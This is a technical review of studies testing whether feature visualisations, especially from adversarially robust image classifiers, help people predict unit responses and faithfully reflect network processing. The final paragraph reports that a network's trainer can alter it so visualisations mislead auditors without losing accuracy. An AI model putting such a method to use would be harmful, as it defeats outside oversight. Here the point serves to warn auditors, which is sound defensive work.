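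Well over half of the gain therefore came without any meaningful target, most likely from shorter gradients, and the direction of the gradients accounted for the rest. On handwritten digits, scrambling more of the target made the gradients shorter but the network less robust, which gradient length alone can't explain. However, the intact targets came from a robust network and may have passed on its robustness for reasons unrelated to how they look. Smoothed targets from a standard network gave 28.00%, no better than scrambled ones.

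A related proposal is to train for stable explanations. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, used class activation maps, which divide a class's score among the regions of the image so that the regional values add up to the score. Suppose an attack changes image x into x′ and the network's decision from class y to class y′. They proved that the total change in the maps for these two classes, added up over all regions, is at least

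f_y(x) − f_y′(x)

which is the margin by which the correct class originally won. To flip the decision, the attack has to lower the score of y, raise that of y′, or both, by at least this much in total. Since the maps add up to the scores, they must change by at least as much. Keeping both maps steady therefore keeps the decision steady.

The proof works for any map whose values add up to the score, even one that no person could understand, so it connects robustness with stable maps but not with understandable ones. It also explains why the maps of both classes matter. Under an L∞ attack of 0.3 on handwritten digits, a network trained to stabilise only the correct class's map was right 12.5% of the time. Also stabilising the other classes' maps, weighted by their probability, raised this to 79%.

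On CIFAR-10, under an attack of 8/255, Boopathy and colleagues' method reached 27% accuracy, compared with 17% for their adversarially trained network. That baseline is weak, since Aggarwal and colleagues' adversarially trained network reached 47% against an attack of the same size. The method also resembles adversarial training, because it still searches for the worst perturbation of each training image, in this case the one that changes the maps most. This makes it a less independent test of the converse than Ganz and colleagues' method. When Boopathy and colleagues visualised a neuron in the resulting network from several different starting images, the same kind of texture appeared each time, much as it did for an adversarially trained network but not for a standard one.

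## Whether visualisations help people predict a unit's response

A person may recognise what a robust network's images show and still be unable to predict how the unit will respond to a new photograph. Researchers measure prediction with a forced-choice task. A participant sees reference images for one unit, such as optimised images or natural exemplars, along with two new photographs. The participant has to pick the photograph that activates the unit strongly over one that activates it very little or pushes its response below zero. Guessing is right 50% of the time, so a higher score means the participants learned something about the unit from the images. The task doesn't require anyone to name the feature or decide beforehand what it is.

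### Optimised images and natural exemplars compared

Borowski and colleagues used this task to test how well the 2017 recipe works for units inside Inception V1. In their first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 channels, 36 chosen at random and nine chosen because they looked easy to interpret. Each trial included nine reference images that raise the channel's response most and nine that lower it most. The two new photographs came from opposite ends of a set of 50,000 ImageNet photographs ranked by the channel's average response, which made the task about as easy as it could be. After each trial, participants learned whether they had been right.

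They chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% with natural exemplars. Without any reference images, they were close to chance. When they were right, they were also more confident with exemplars and about 3.7 seconds faster. A second experiment, with 13 lay participants and 10 experts, varied the number of reference images. The group later repeated the comparison online with 260 people, as Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) report in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*

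| Experiment | Reference images | Correct with optimised images | Correct with natural exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 10 people | Nine high, nine low | 82% | 92% |
| Second, 23 people | Nine high, nine low | 72% | 91% |
| Second, 23 people | One high | About 65% | 73% |
| Online, 260 people | Nine high, nine low | 65% | 84% |

The experiments in the first two rows used the same layout, but their scores for optimised images differ by ten points. The channels and participants were different, so comparing scores across experiments is risky. Exemplars still did better than optimised images in every row, and experts had no significant advantage over lay people.

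Hand-picked channels were only slightly easier than random ones in this task, although critics had suspected that published visualisations look convincing because researchers pick the best units. The differences between individual channels were much larger. For one channel, four of the ten participants were right with optimised images and nine with exemplars, while for another it was the other way round. Borowski and colleagues say they were often surprised that participants had found the correct photograph, and could not see how they had done it.

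Optimised images usually excite a channel about ten times as strongly as natural exemplars do. When Borowski and colleagues stopped the optimisation once the response matched the exemplars', the images had little contrast and showed hardly anything meaningful. With this method, then, an image becomes readable only when it excites the channel far beyond its usual range.

One objection is that testing on photographs favours exemplars, because they are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want explanations of how a unit responds to natural images, so photographs are the right test. Exemplars may also help when they share a background, because a participant can choose the new photograph with that background and often be right without learning what the unit detects.

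### Covering part of a photograph

Optimised images are supposed to be better at separating what causes a unit's response from what merely appears alongside the cause. To test this, Zimmermann and colleagues showed participants two copies of the same photograph, each with a plain square covering 16% of the picture. In one copy, the square was placed where it lowered the unit's response most, and in the other, where the response stayed highest. Participants had to choose the copy that produced the stronger response. Because both copies had the same subject and background, matching whole scenes would help participants little.

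The experiment covered 18 channels of Inception V1. Each of five groups of 50 online participants saw a different kind of reference image:

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine optimised images | About 67% |
| Nine natural exemplars, five exemplars with four optimised images, or exemplars blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |

Only the group without references differed significantly from the others. Natural exemplars no longer had an advantage, possibly because some of it had come from matching scenes. The new task was also harder and left out the images that lower a unit's response, which could also explain the change. Either way, optimised images gave no better idea of what causes a response than ordinary photographs did.

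The gain of seven points is small. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered scores 63% without using any information about the unit, and so does always choosing the copy in which the square hides the more uniform area. Carelessness can't explain the low scores, because the two lead authors did only 1–6 points better than the online participants when they took the test themselves. Some channels were easy, including one that seems to respond to yellow and black, but on one channel people did clearly worse than chance. People did better when the two copies produced very different responses.

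A square of fixed size cannot cover a dog's eye without also covering much of the face, so the task may fail to measure the kind of precise knowledge that optimised images are meant to give.

### A robust and a standard ResNet-50

Both studies used a network with ordinary training. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) applied the original task to nine networks. Two of them, a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one, allow a direct test of the claim about robustness with human participants. The others were GoogLeNet, a wider ResNet-50, DenseNet-201, ConvNeXt-B, a vision transformer, and versions of ResNet-50 and the transformer first trained on 400 million captioned images. The study mainly tested whether larger networks and datasets make units easier to understand, and found that they did not.

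For each network, the researchers chose 84 units by picking a layer at random and then a unit within it. The units came from most of the network's depth, whereas Engstrom and colleagues visualised only neurons in the second-to-last layer. For each network and each kind of reference image, 63 online participants completed 40 trials, so 30 people judged each unit. Including the harder trials described below, the study covered 767 units, with more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people. The researchers kept about 76,000 responses after quality checks, which removed answers from people who, for example, missed obvious trials or took part twice.

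The optimised images came from an extended version of the 2017 recipe, with the diversity term. No single weight for this term suits every network, so a program chose, for each unit, the largest weight at which the images still excited the unit at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset. Zimmermann and colleagues had to leave the transformers out of this part because they did not trust the method of Ghiasi and colleagues. The strong noise that this method adds to the image seemed to make the search random, and without the noise the images became unintelligible.

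People did significantly better with the robust network's optimised images than with those of the standard ResNet-50. The paper calls this gain "substantial" but shows the two scores only as bars in a chart. The robust network also significantly outperformed every other network except GoogLeNet, for which the recipe was designed. For all nine networks, including the robust one, natural exemplars were still far more helpful than optimised images, with scores around 80%.

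This comparison is better controlled than Engstrom and colleagues' comparison with regularised images, because the two networks have the same design and both sets of images come from the same regularised search. Adversarial training therefore helps even when the search already favours natural-looking images. The study does not test how well people can predict a unit's response from images made by a plain search on a robust network, the method that made these networks famous.

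Whether the robust network's units are themselves easier to understand is less clear. If they were, people should also have done better with natural exemplars, which show the same units without any optimisation. The paper reports no comparable gain with exemplars, and most differences between networks in that condition were not significant. The simplest reading is that robust training improved the optimised images more than the units. This also counts against an explanation based on superposition, because if the robust network's channels had become less polysemantic, their exemplars should have become more consistent too.

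The way the program set the diversity term may have contributed to the gain. A standard network's response is easier to raise than a robust network's, so the program may have given diversity a larger weight in the standard network's images while still reaching the required response. Because the diversity term can add unrelated details, the larger weight could have made those images more confusing. Comparing the two networks again without the term would show whether it contributed to the gain.

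When planning the study, the researchers decided that a difference of ten percentage points between two networks would matter in practice. In a small pilot on themselves and their colleagues, GoogLeNet and the robust ResNet-50 differed by about that much. Overall, they reported finding "no practically relevant" differences between any of the networks. This fairly summarises the scores for natural exemplars, but it fits poorly with their own description of the robust network's gain with optimised images.

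Participants also rated their confidence. With natural exemplars, confident answers were more often correct for almost every network, but with optimised images this was true for two networks at most. People who relied on optimised images were wrong more often and had little sense of when they were wrong.

### Less extreme photographs

In all these trials, the two photographs were among the most and least activating in the whole dataset. Most photographs fall far from either extreme, so Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task with less extreme photographs and the same reference images, using the standard ResNet-50 and the version trained on captions. In the medium condition, the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile of the unit's responses, which means that roughly 12,800 of the dataset's about 1.28 million photographs activated the unit more strongly.

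Even this small change brought scores with optimised images close to chance, so the researchers did not test those images at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Scores with natural exemplars also fell sharply, and they fell further at those two percentiles. Units that were easy in the original task did not necessarily stay easy in the harder ones.

The harder task would be unfair if a unit's behaviour changed abruptly just below its highest responses, because the reference images would then show the wrong behaviour. The researchers looked at the responses of 15 GoogLeNet units and found a single peak that tapers off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top. This makes an abrupt change less likely but does not rule it out. A polysemantic unit could respond most strongly to cats and a little less strongly to cars, and the two sets of responses could overlap enough to form one smooth curve.

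The robust ResNet-50 was not part of this experiment, so its gain has been shown only on the easiest trials. That gain does not guarantee a better result on harder trials, because exemplars for the standard network did even better on the easiest trials and still became much less useful on the harder ones. A test of the robust network on harder trials is probably the most important one missing for anyone who wants to use visualisations to predict how a network will respond to ordinary photographs.

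### Answering by elimination

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, argue that the forced-choice task has a more basic flaw, because participants can answer correctly without any idea of what the unit responds to. Participants see nine images that lower the unit's response as well as nine that raise it. If the images that lower it all show corn and one of the two new photographs shows corn, the other must be the answer. Some of Borowski and colleagues' participants had described using this strategy.

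Colin and colleagues took trials for two of the networks from the 2023 study and replaced the nine most activating images with images from the middle of the ranking, around place 25,000 out of 50,000, which gave almost no information about the unit. They kept the images that lower the response. If the task measured only whether people understand what excites a unit, the scores should have dropped to 50%.

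| Network | Trials | Score without informative high images | 95% confidence interval | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2,480 | 60.0% | 58.1–62.0% | 83% |
| ViT-B/32 | 1,840 | 53.6% | 51.3–55.9% | 80% |

The original scores are for natural exemplars. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines from them and conclude that the order of the two networks reverses, since the transformer is about 26 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 only 23. But subtraction is a harsh correction for a network with a high baseline, because it leaves less room for improvement. An alternative is to ask what share of the remaining errors the informative images remove. If b is the baseline and k is this share, the score is

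b + (1 − b)k

For ResNet-50, k is 0.23/0.40, or about 57.5%. For the transformer, it is 0.264/0.464, or about 56.9%. The two networks are practically equal by this measure. The control experiment therefore shows that the raw scores are not strictly comparable, but not which network is easier to understand.

Colin and colleagues did not run the control on the robust ResNet-50 or with optimised images. In the trials with optimised images, the low references are also synthetic, made by driving the unit's response down. If robust training makes these images easier to read too, it also makes elimination easier. Part of the robust network's gain could then come from people recognising what lowers the unit's response.

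This could explain the whole gain only if the robust network's baseline exceeded the standard network's by at least as much as the gain. The two baselines that Colin and colleagues measured differ by 6.4 points, so a difference of several points is plausible, but a gain of ten points or more would be harder to explain this way. Running the same control on both ResNet-50s, with optimised images, would test this directly.

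People who succeed by elimination are still predicting the unit's response. Someone who knows that corn suppresses a unit has learned something true about it from the images. The criticism therefore does little to weaken the claim that robust networks' visualisations help people predict responses. It matters more for the claim that people understand what excites the unit.

The criticism also does not undermine the main result about natural exemplars. In Borowski and colleagues' second experiment, some trials had no low references, so people could not use this kind of elimination. They still did better than chance with a single optimised image, and even better with a single exemplar.

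### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues propose two tasks that participants can't solve by eliminating a wrong photograph. They apply the tasks to features from sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons, because superposition may affect neurons in some networks more than in others. For each feature, participants see an optimised image made with MACO, nine natural exemplars, and heat maps that mark where the feature is active in each exemplar.

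In the first task, participants get a new photograph and click where they expect the feature to be active. A heat map for the new photograph provides the answer. The score depends on the rank of the clicked point among all points of the map, adjusted so that a point with average activity counts as 0.5. Let p be the share of points that are less active than the clicked one, and m the same share for a point of average activity. The score is

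0.5 × p/m if p is below m

0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise

Suppose the feature is active in only a small area, so that 80% of the points lie below the average. A click at the 90th percentile then scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1/0.2 = 0.75, and a click at the 40th scores 0.25. Without the adjustment, features with small and large active areas would have different chance levels.

In the second task, participants describe the feature in their own words and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues use CLIP to measure how well each description matches the most active parts of the exemplars, and call this score plausibility. Unrelated descriptions score about 0.19. They also use a language model to measure how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are. The results below come from about 13,400 responses by 377 people, and the pointing scores are multiplied by 100.

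| Network | Training | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | Class labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Class labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

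ViT-B did better than the four general-purpose networks of the same size on all three measures of understanding. People were most confident about DINOv2, although it had the lowest scores for pointing and agreement. A feature can evidently seem clear to people who are wrong about it, which is a good reason not to judge visualisations by how convincing they look.

The best predictor of a network's score was how tightly its features concentrated on small areas of the image. The rank correlation with the pointing score was 0.91. Accuracy on standard benchmarks did not predict the scores, but a sample of only six networks could easily miss a moderate relationship.

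The pointing task may also have a shortcut. Colin and colleagues chose the features that matter most for the network's classification of particular photographs, and these often lie on the main object. A participant who always clicks on the main object could therefore score above 50 without understanding the feature. In the occlusion experiment, a similar rule was enough to score 63%. Testing a group who see the new photograph but no explanation would show how much of the score comes from this shortcut.

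None of these results isolates the value of feature visualisation, because every participant saw the optimised image together with exemplars and heat maps. Someone could ignore the optimised image and still do well. The study also didn't include a robust network, and Colin and colleagues list robustness as a factor that may affect interpretability but that they did not examine. Their tasks would suit a comparison of the two ResNet-50s if some participants saw only the optimised images.

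### User studies of newer methods

Better search methods might make optimised images as useful as exemplars for predicting a unit's response. The experiments by Borowski, Zimmermann and their colleagues all used versions of the 2017 method, not newer ones such as MACO and VITAL.

Görgün and colleagues tested VITAL with 58 people. Participants first rated how well an image matched the name of its class. They then rated how well images for neurons inside the network matched the photograph patches that excite those neurons most. Finally, they labelled class images without seeing the name, and a text model measured how close each label was to the correct class. VITAL received many more high ratings than the other methods. In the labelling task, its median similarity was more than 0.2 higher, and its worst 5% of images reached about 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the other methods.

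The first and third parts measure whether people can recognise the images, without asking them to predict a response. The second part is closer to prediction, but its design favours VITAL. VITAL optimises its image to match the network's responses to such patches, so asking whether the image and the patches look alike largely tests whether the optimisation worked. MACO, the only competitor in this part, does not optimise for that match.

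Görgün and colleagues also ran a simpler multiple-choice test, following the procedure Fel and colleagues used for MACO, and VITAL did best there too. This is better evidence than a rating because an answer can be wrong, but the test again compared methods on standard networks. Showing people VITAL's images beside the photographs they are based on, and asking them to predict responses to less extreme photographs, would show whether the synthetic images add anything.

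### Scoring without people

Human experiments are too expensive to cover a whole network. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing each of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They released their data so that others could look for a cheaper measure. They also tested whether units are easier to understand if they are active in only one small part of the image or respond to very few images, but neither property predicted how well people did.

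Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, introduced a score that works better. As Colin and colleagues describe it, the score replaces the human participant with a measure of how similar two images look to people. This measure is used to compare the new photographs with the reference images automatically, and a unit gets a high score if the comparison tends to pick the right photograph. The score correlates well with the human results for individual units.

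The automated score also reproduces the 2023 study's ranking of networks, according to Brendel Group's *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, a page of interactive charts for the project. That study included the robust ResNet-50, but agreement on a whole ranking is weak evidence about any one pair of networks in it. A score that imitates the forced-choice task probably also shares its weaknesses. If the low reference images reveal the answer to people, they can do the same for a similarity measure, and a network with a high baseline would again look more interpretable than it is.

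Colin and colleagues note that the differences between networks in this automated score come mainly from a small number of units that are very hard to interpret, which they link to superposition. This would help to explain why the human study, which tested only 84 units from each network, found so little difference between networks. It also raises the question of whether robust training makes typical units clearer or mainly reduces the number of incomprehensible ones. Researchers could answer this by scoring every unit of both ResNet-50s automatically and having people check only a sample of the results.

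## Whether visualisations reflect the processing of ordinary images

The forced-choice experiments measure what people learn from an image, but not how the network arrives at its response. A visualisation is faithful if the network processes it in the same way as ordinary photographs. Zhou and colleagues use the word more loosely, for any image that strongly activates the feature. The static produced by plain gradient ascent would be highly faithful by that definition, so this section uses the stricter one.

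A visualisation can reflect how a network processes photographs and still be hard for people to recognise. Görgün and colleagues plotted the activity of a network's second-to-last layer for photographs and visualisations of five dog breeds. The photographs formed five separate groups. Images from DeepInversion fell into the right groups, although it is hard to recognise a dog in them. Images from the Fourier method all landed on one spot, away from the photographs. The plot reduces the layer's activity to two dimensions, so it shows distances only roughly.

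The network may also process a readable image differently from a photograph. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) compared photographs with generated pictures of the same content, and the generated ones often activated hidden neurons more weakly or less stably. In *CoSy* (2024), by contrast, the output neurons for 50 classes responded to realistic generated images about as strongly as to photographs. The studies differ in method, but together they suggest that generated images and photographs can produce similar responses in the last layer even when responses in earlier layers differ.

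### Comparing activity layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues turned faithfulness into a measurable check. They used class units in the last layer of Inception V1, because there it is clear what each unit should respond to, and visualised them with the 2017 method. The check works as follows:

1. Choose ten ImageNet classes at random and make ten visualisations of each. Keep only those photographs of the classes that the network labels correctly.
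2. Run all the images through the network and record the activations in each of its 138 layers and sub-layers.
3. In each layer, compute Spearman's rank correlation between the activations for two images. It is 1 if both images put the layer's values in the same order, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.
4. Average this correlation over pairs of photographs from the same class (r_same), pairs of photographs from different classes (r_diff), and pairs of a photograph and a visualisation of its class (r_vis).
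5. Rescale the result:

(r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

A score of 1 means that the visualisation resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another. A score of 0 means that it resembles them no more than photographs of some other class do. If the correlation in a layer were 0.5 between photographs of the same class, 0.3 between photographs of different classes, and 0.32 between the visualisation and photographs of its class, the score would be (0.32 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1. Comparing every pair of photographs from different classes in ImageNet's validation set would have taken about 1,800 years, so the researchers used a sample.

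The score stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, a visualisation of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

A low score in the earliest layers would not matter much, since a visualisation may have unusual colours and edges and still show the right object. The middle layers matter more because they include units that respond to parts of objects, such as paws and ears. The rise in the score in the final layers is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it looks. The search directly maximises a unit in the last layer, so the layers just before it must produce something that excites that unit.

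Borowski and colleagues measured very strong responses to optimised images, but the strength of these responses alone cannot explain the low scores, because multiplying every value in a layer by ten would not change the order of the values.

The visualisations might also fail simply because they are unlike the training photographs. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues recomputed both baselines with photographs from two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard networks are 10–15% less accurate on it. NINCO contains only objects outside ImageNet's classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in either collection still resembled one another more than visualisations resembled ImageNet photographs. An ordinary change of dataset is therefore not enough to explain the result, though visualisations may differ much more from the training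 data than either collection does.

Layout may account for part of the gap. The largest layer has 802,816 values, one for each of 64 channels at 112 × 112 positions, and the correlation treats the same channel at two positions as two separate values. Photographs of a class often share a layout, such as an animal in the middle with sky above. A visualisation with dogs' heads scattered across it could use the same channels as a photograph of a dog and still have a low correlation. Comparing each channel's average over all positions would remove this effect.

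Passing the check would not prove that a visualisation is faithful either. Suppose every cow in the training data stands on grass and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow in a meadow would pass but would mislead a viewer about what the unit detects. Similar activity also does not show that the network uses that activity in the same way. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), which studies methods for finding the important parts of an image, treats similar activations as evidence that two internal states are close, and uses a separate intervention to test what the output depends on.

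### Visualisations that start from a photograph

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a method that does pass the check on Inception V1. The search starts from a photograph x₀ and maximises

f(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

where f is the unit's response and h is the activity of an early layer. The penalty lets the image change as long as that layer still responds to it much as it did to the photograph. The method also uses the Fourier basis, random crops and added noise.

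The researchers applied it to 1,751 correctly labelled photographs from 50 classes, raising the logit of each photograph's own class. They then measured how well the activity for each new image correlated with that for photographs of the same class, excluding the one it started from. Conventional visualisations correlated poorly. With a moderate λ, the accentuated images correlated with the photographs better than the photographs correlated with one another. With no penalty, the images drifted towards conventional visualisations. With too strong a penalty, the correlations were excellent in the early layers but worse in the later ones.

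The test is easier for this method than for a search from noise. Each search begins at a photograph that would already pass, keeps much of its layout, and penalises changes to the activations of an early layer. The result does show that gradient ascent on a standard network can stay within the range of normal activity. People can still misread the images. When the researchers accentuated the "school bus" logit in a photograph of an iguana, parts of a bus appeared, although the network had detected nothing like a bus in the original. They therefore recommend showing only the regions that contributed to the unit's original response.

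### Robust networks

The most useful way to test the claim that robust networks are more interpretable would be to run the same check on a standard and a robust network of the same design. Geirhos and colleagues and *Feature Accentuation* both used Inception V1, and no published study appears to have run the check on a robust network. It is therefore an open question whether readable images from robust networks are also faithful.

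Geirhos and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with L∞ perturbations of 4/255. Its responses to visualisations and to photographs were closer in size than those of a standard ResNet-50, and a few units responded slightly more strongly to some photographs than to their own visualisations. The search therefore seems to go less far beyond the normal range on a robust network. Even so, a small classifier trained to tell Inception V1's visualisations from photographs also recognised the robust network's visualisations, with 99.19% accuracy on the combined task. Two images can also excite a unit equally through different intermediate units, which is why the check covers every layer.

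Off-manifold robustness gives a reason to expect a better score, since a search that mostly changes an image in the ways photographs vary should disturb the early layers less. But robust training may also change how similarly the network processes two photographs, so each network would need its own baselines.

### What the highest and lowest points reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether a better search could make visualisations fully reliable. They supposed that the search finds the exact images that excite a unit most and least, and that a viewer knows the unit's response to both. They proved that, for most kinds of function, no rule can reliably predict the unit's response to other images from this information.

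Let x be the brightness of a one-pixel image, from 0 to 1. Two units have responses that increase throughout this range, from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, but at x = 0.5 the first unit's response is 0.1 and the second's is 0.9. Their visualisations are identical, so a viewer has to predict the same response for both. At x = 0.5, any prediction is wrong by at least 0.4 for at least one of them. Moving the two responses at x = 0.5 closer to 0 and 1 brings this minimum error as close to 0.5 as one likes.

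A guess halfway between a function's lowest and highest responses is never wrong by more than half the range. According to the first main theorem, the visualisation allows no better guarantee. For any rule that predicts responses from the visualisation, and almost any function, another function of the same kind has the same visualisation, but the rule is wrong about it by at least half the range at some input. The second theorem gives another negative result, for the easier task of judging whether a response is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

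The table shows what a viewer can reliably predict for every input, depending on what is already known about the unit.

| What the viewer knows about the response | Exact value | Approximate value | Closer to maximum or minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | No |
| It comes from a neural network | No | No | No |
| It comes from a network with the lowest possible average error on some data | No | No | No |
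| It is Lipschitz with a known constant L | No | No | Only for small L |
| It is piecewise affine (made of straight or flat pieces) | No | No | No |
| It is monotonic (never falls, or never rises, as the inputs grow) | No | No | No |
| It is convex (bowl-shaped) | No | No | No |
| It is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant), with several inputs | No | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
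| It is constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Knowing that the function comes from a neural network does not help, because a large enough network can compute any piecewise affine function, including both of those in the example. Knowing that the network was trained does not help either, because each function is the best possible answer for some training data. Nor does knowing that the function is monotonic, since both functions rise throughout. Knowing that it is convex rules out some possibilities, but reduces the guaranteed error only from half the range to a quarter.

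The result for affine functions is the most surprising, because a weighted sum is so simple. With two pixels, x₁ and x₂, the functions x₁ and 1 − x₂ both reach their minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 0). But at (1, 1), the first is 1 and the second is 0. This ambiguity arises because every pixel has a fixed range, so the best image sets each pixel to one end of its range. Geirhos and colleagues note that a regulariser could remove the ambiguity. If the search limits the image's norm instead, the best image is proportional to the weights, so a viewer could recover them. For the linear example from earlier sections, that image would consist mostly of static, which a computer but not a person could use to predict every response.

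### The Lipschitz condition

A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its response never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs. This restricts what can happen between the peak and the lowest point:

f(x) ≥ f_max − L × (distance from x to the peak)

f(x) ≤ f_min + L × (distance from x to the lowest point)

In the one-pixel example, suppose that the viewer knows L. The possible responses at x = 0.5 are then:

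| L | Possible responses at x = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 2 or more | 0 to 1 |
| 1.8 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| 1.2 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 1 | exactly 0.5 |

Once L reaches 2, the theorem rules out judgements that are reliable for every input. Below 2, the range of possible middle responses narrows, but a viewer still can't tell whether the middle response is above or below 0.5 until L falls to 1, where only a straight line fits. Inputs near the peak can be judged more reliably, since even with L = 2 the response at x = 0.9 must be at least 0.8.

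In general, a response is certain to be closer to the maximum if the input lies within

(f_max − f_min) / (2L)

of the visualisation. Since the function has to get from its minimum to its maximum without exceeding L, this radius can be at most half the distance between the most and least exciting images. Geirhos and colleagues measure distance by the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the radius is never more than 0.5. A photograph with one white pixel where the visualisation has a black one is already outside it. For real photographs, then, even the smallest possible constant guarantees very little.

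### Whether adversarial training provides a small constant

Adversarial training encourages a network to change its output slowly, but only near the training images, so it does not ensure that the network meets the Lipschitz condition. *CLIP* (2021), a paper on training networks to have small Lipschitz constants (unrelated to the image-and-text model CLIP), describes the effect as local robustness around the training samples. Engstrom and colleagues trained against perturbations of length 3. Two images of the same size whose pixel values typically differ by 0.3 are about 116 apart, and training does not directly restrict what the network does over most of that distance. Adversarial training also acts on the classification loss, while the theorem requires a limit on the response of the unit under study.

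The viewer would also have to know the constant. Computing it exactly for a deep network is NP-hard, so an efficient general method probably does not exist. One can calculate an upper bound, but *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains that a standard bound grows exponentially with the network's depth and may be far larger than the constant itself. The network's output may change much more slowly around a particular image. A local bound can rule out adversarial examples near a photograph, but it does not help to predict the response to that photograph from a distant visualisation.

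Longer adversarial training may even increase the constant. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) derives a lower bound on the constant that grows as the network fits its adversarial training examples more closely. A network that gives different answers for nearby images with different labels must change its output quickly somewhere between them.

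In *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020) give direct evidence that robustness does not extend to all of pixel space. They tested how confident networks are about images that belong to none of their classes. They also trained networks with their own method, RATIO, which adds a second adversarial term that trains the network to assign equal confidence to every class for images from an unrelated collection, even under the worst small perturbation. The table includes results for CIFAR-10 and for SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Both have ten classes, so equal confidence would be 10% for each class.

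| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under L2 attack of 0.5 | Average confidence on unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 96.2% | 0.0% | 62.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 90.8% | 70.4% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | RATIO | 93.5% | 70.5% | 33.9% |
| SVHN | Standard | 97.3% | 0.9% | 61.5% |
| SVHN | Adversarial | 94.4% | 68.1% | 67.1% |
| SVHN | RATIO | 96.8% | 64.8% | 11.1% |

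Adversarial training made the networks far more robust on images from their own dataset, but it barely reduced their confidence on unrelated images and, on SVHN, increased it. A search from noise starts among such unrelated images. Augustin and colleagues report that adversarially trained networks can become highly confident there without any features of the class appearing, while RATIO's networks typically become confident only once such features are visible. RATIO therefore extends the robust region, which should help visualisation, but it still gives no constant that holds for all possible images.

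Some networks are designed to have a known Lipschitz constant. In *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Serrurier (2022) trained networks with a constant of 1, using a loss from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. The networks' input gradients had little noise and concentrated on the important parts of the image. On ImageNet, the gradients also matched human explanations unusually well.

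Even this does not make the theorem's guarantee useful for photographs, because its reach depends on the size of the constant L relative to the range of the unit's responses. If the responses range over 10 and L is 1 in Euclidean distance, the guarantee covers images within 5 of the visualisation, far less than the 116 above. Serrurier's results support the claim that such networks have readable gradients more strongly than the claim that a visualisation predicts their behaviour.

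### Using visualisations to form hypotheses

The theorems set a stricter standard than most users need. They require correct predictions for every possible input, including static that no camera would produce. Someone studying a classifier mostly wants to know how it responds to photographs, and may be satisfied with predictions that are usually right. The theorems also prove only that misleading functions exist, not that training often produces them, so they are compatible with people scoring above chance in the forced-choice experiments.

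Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the typical case as an open problem. They note that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which a network could easily learn. But such functions could still be rare among the units of networks trained on photographs. The theorems also extend to natural exemplars, because two functions can share their ten highest points and differ everywhere else. People nevertheless predict responses well from exemplars, so a method can be useful in practice without guarantees.

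A small experiment suggests that visualisations are more trustworthy for some units than for others. For 84 units of Inception V1, Geirhos and colleagues started searches from highly activating photographs and measured how much the gradient turned between steps. People had found units easier to predict when the gradient turned less in the first steps (a rank correlation of −0.36). How far the whole path strayed from a straight line showed no relationship with predictability. The researchers call the evidence preliminary.

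The layer-by-layer check is harder to dismiss than the theorems because it uses real photographs and an unaltered network. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that researchers should use feature visualisation to explore a network, not to confirm claims about it. A visualisation that resembles fur can suggest that a unit detects fur, but confirming this requires other evidence, such as photographs of fur that excite the unit and photographs of dogs without visible fur that do not. *Feature Visualization* warned in 2017 that the method alone would never give a fully satisfactory understanding.

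Natural exemplars are the obvious images to use alongside visualisations, because they are ordinary photographs and pass the check by definition. Changing one part of a photograph and measuring the response tests a specific hypothesis more directly.

Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone with access to a network, standard or robust, can alter it so that its visualisations mislead while its accuracy barely changes. They advise regulators and other outside auditors not to rely on visualisations of a network they did not train, because whoever trained it may have something to hide.

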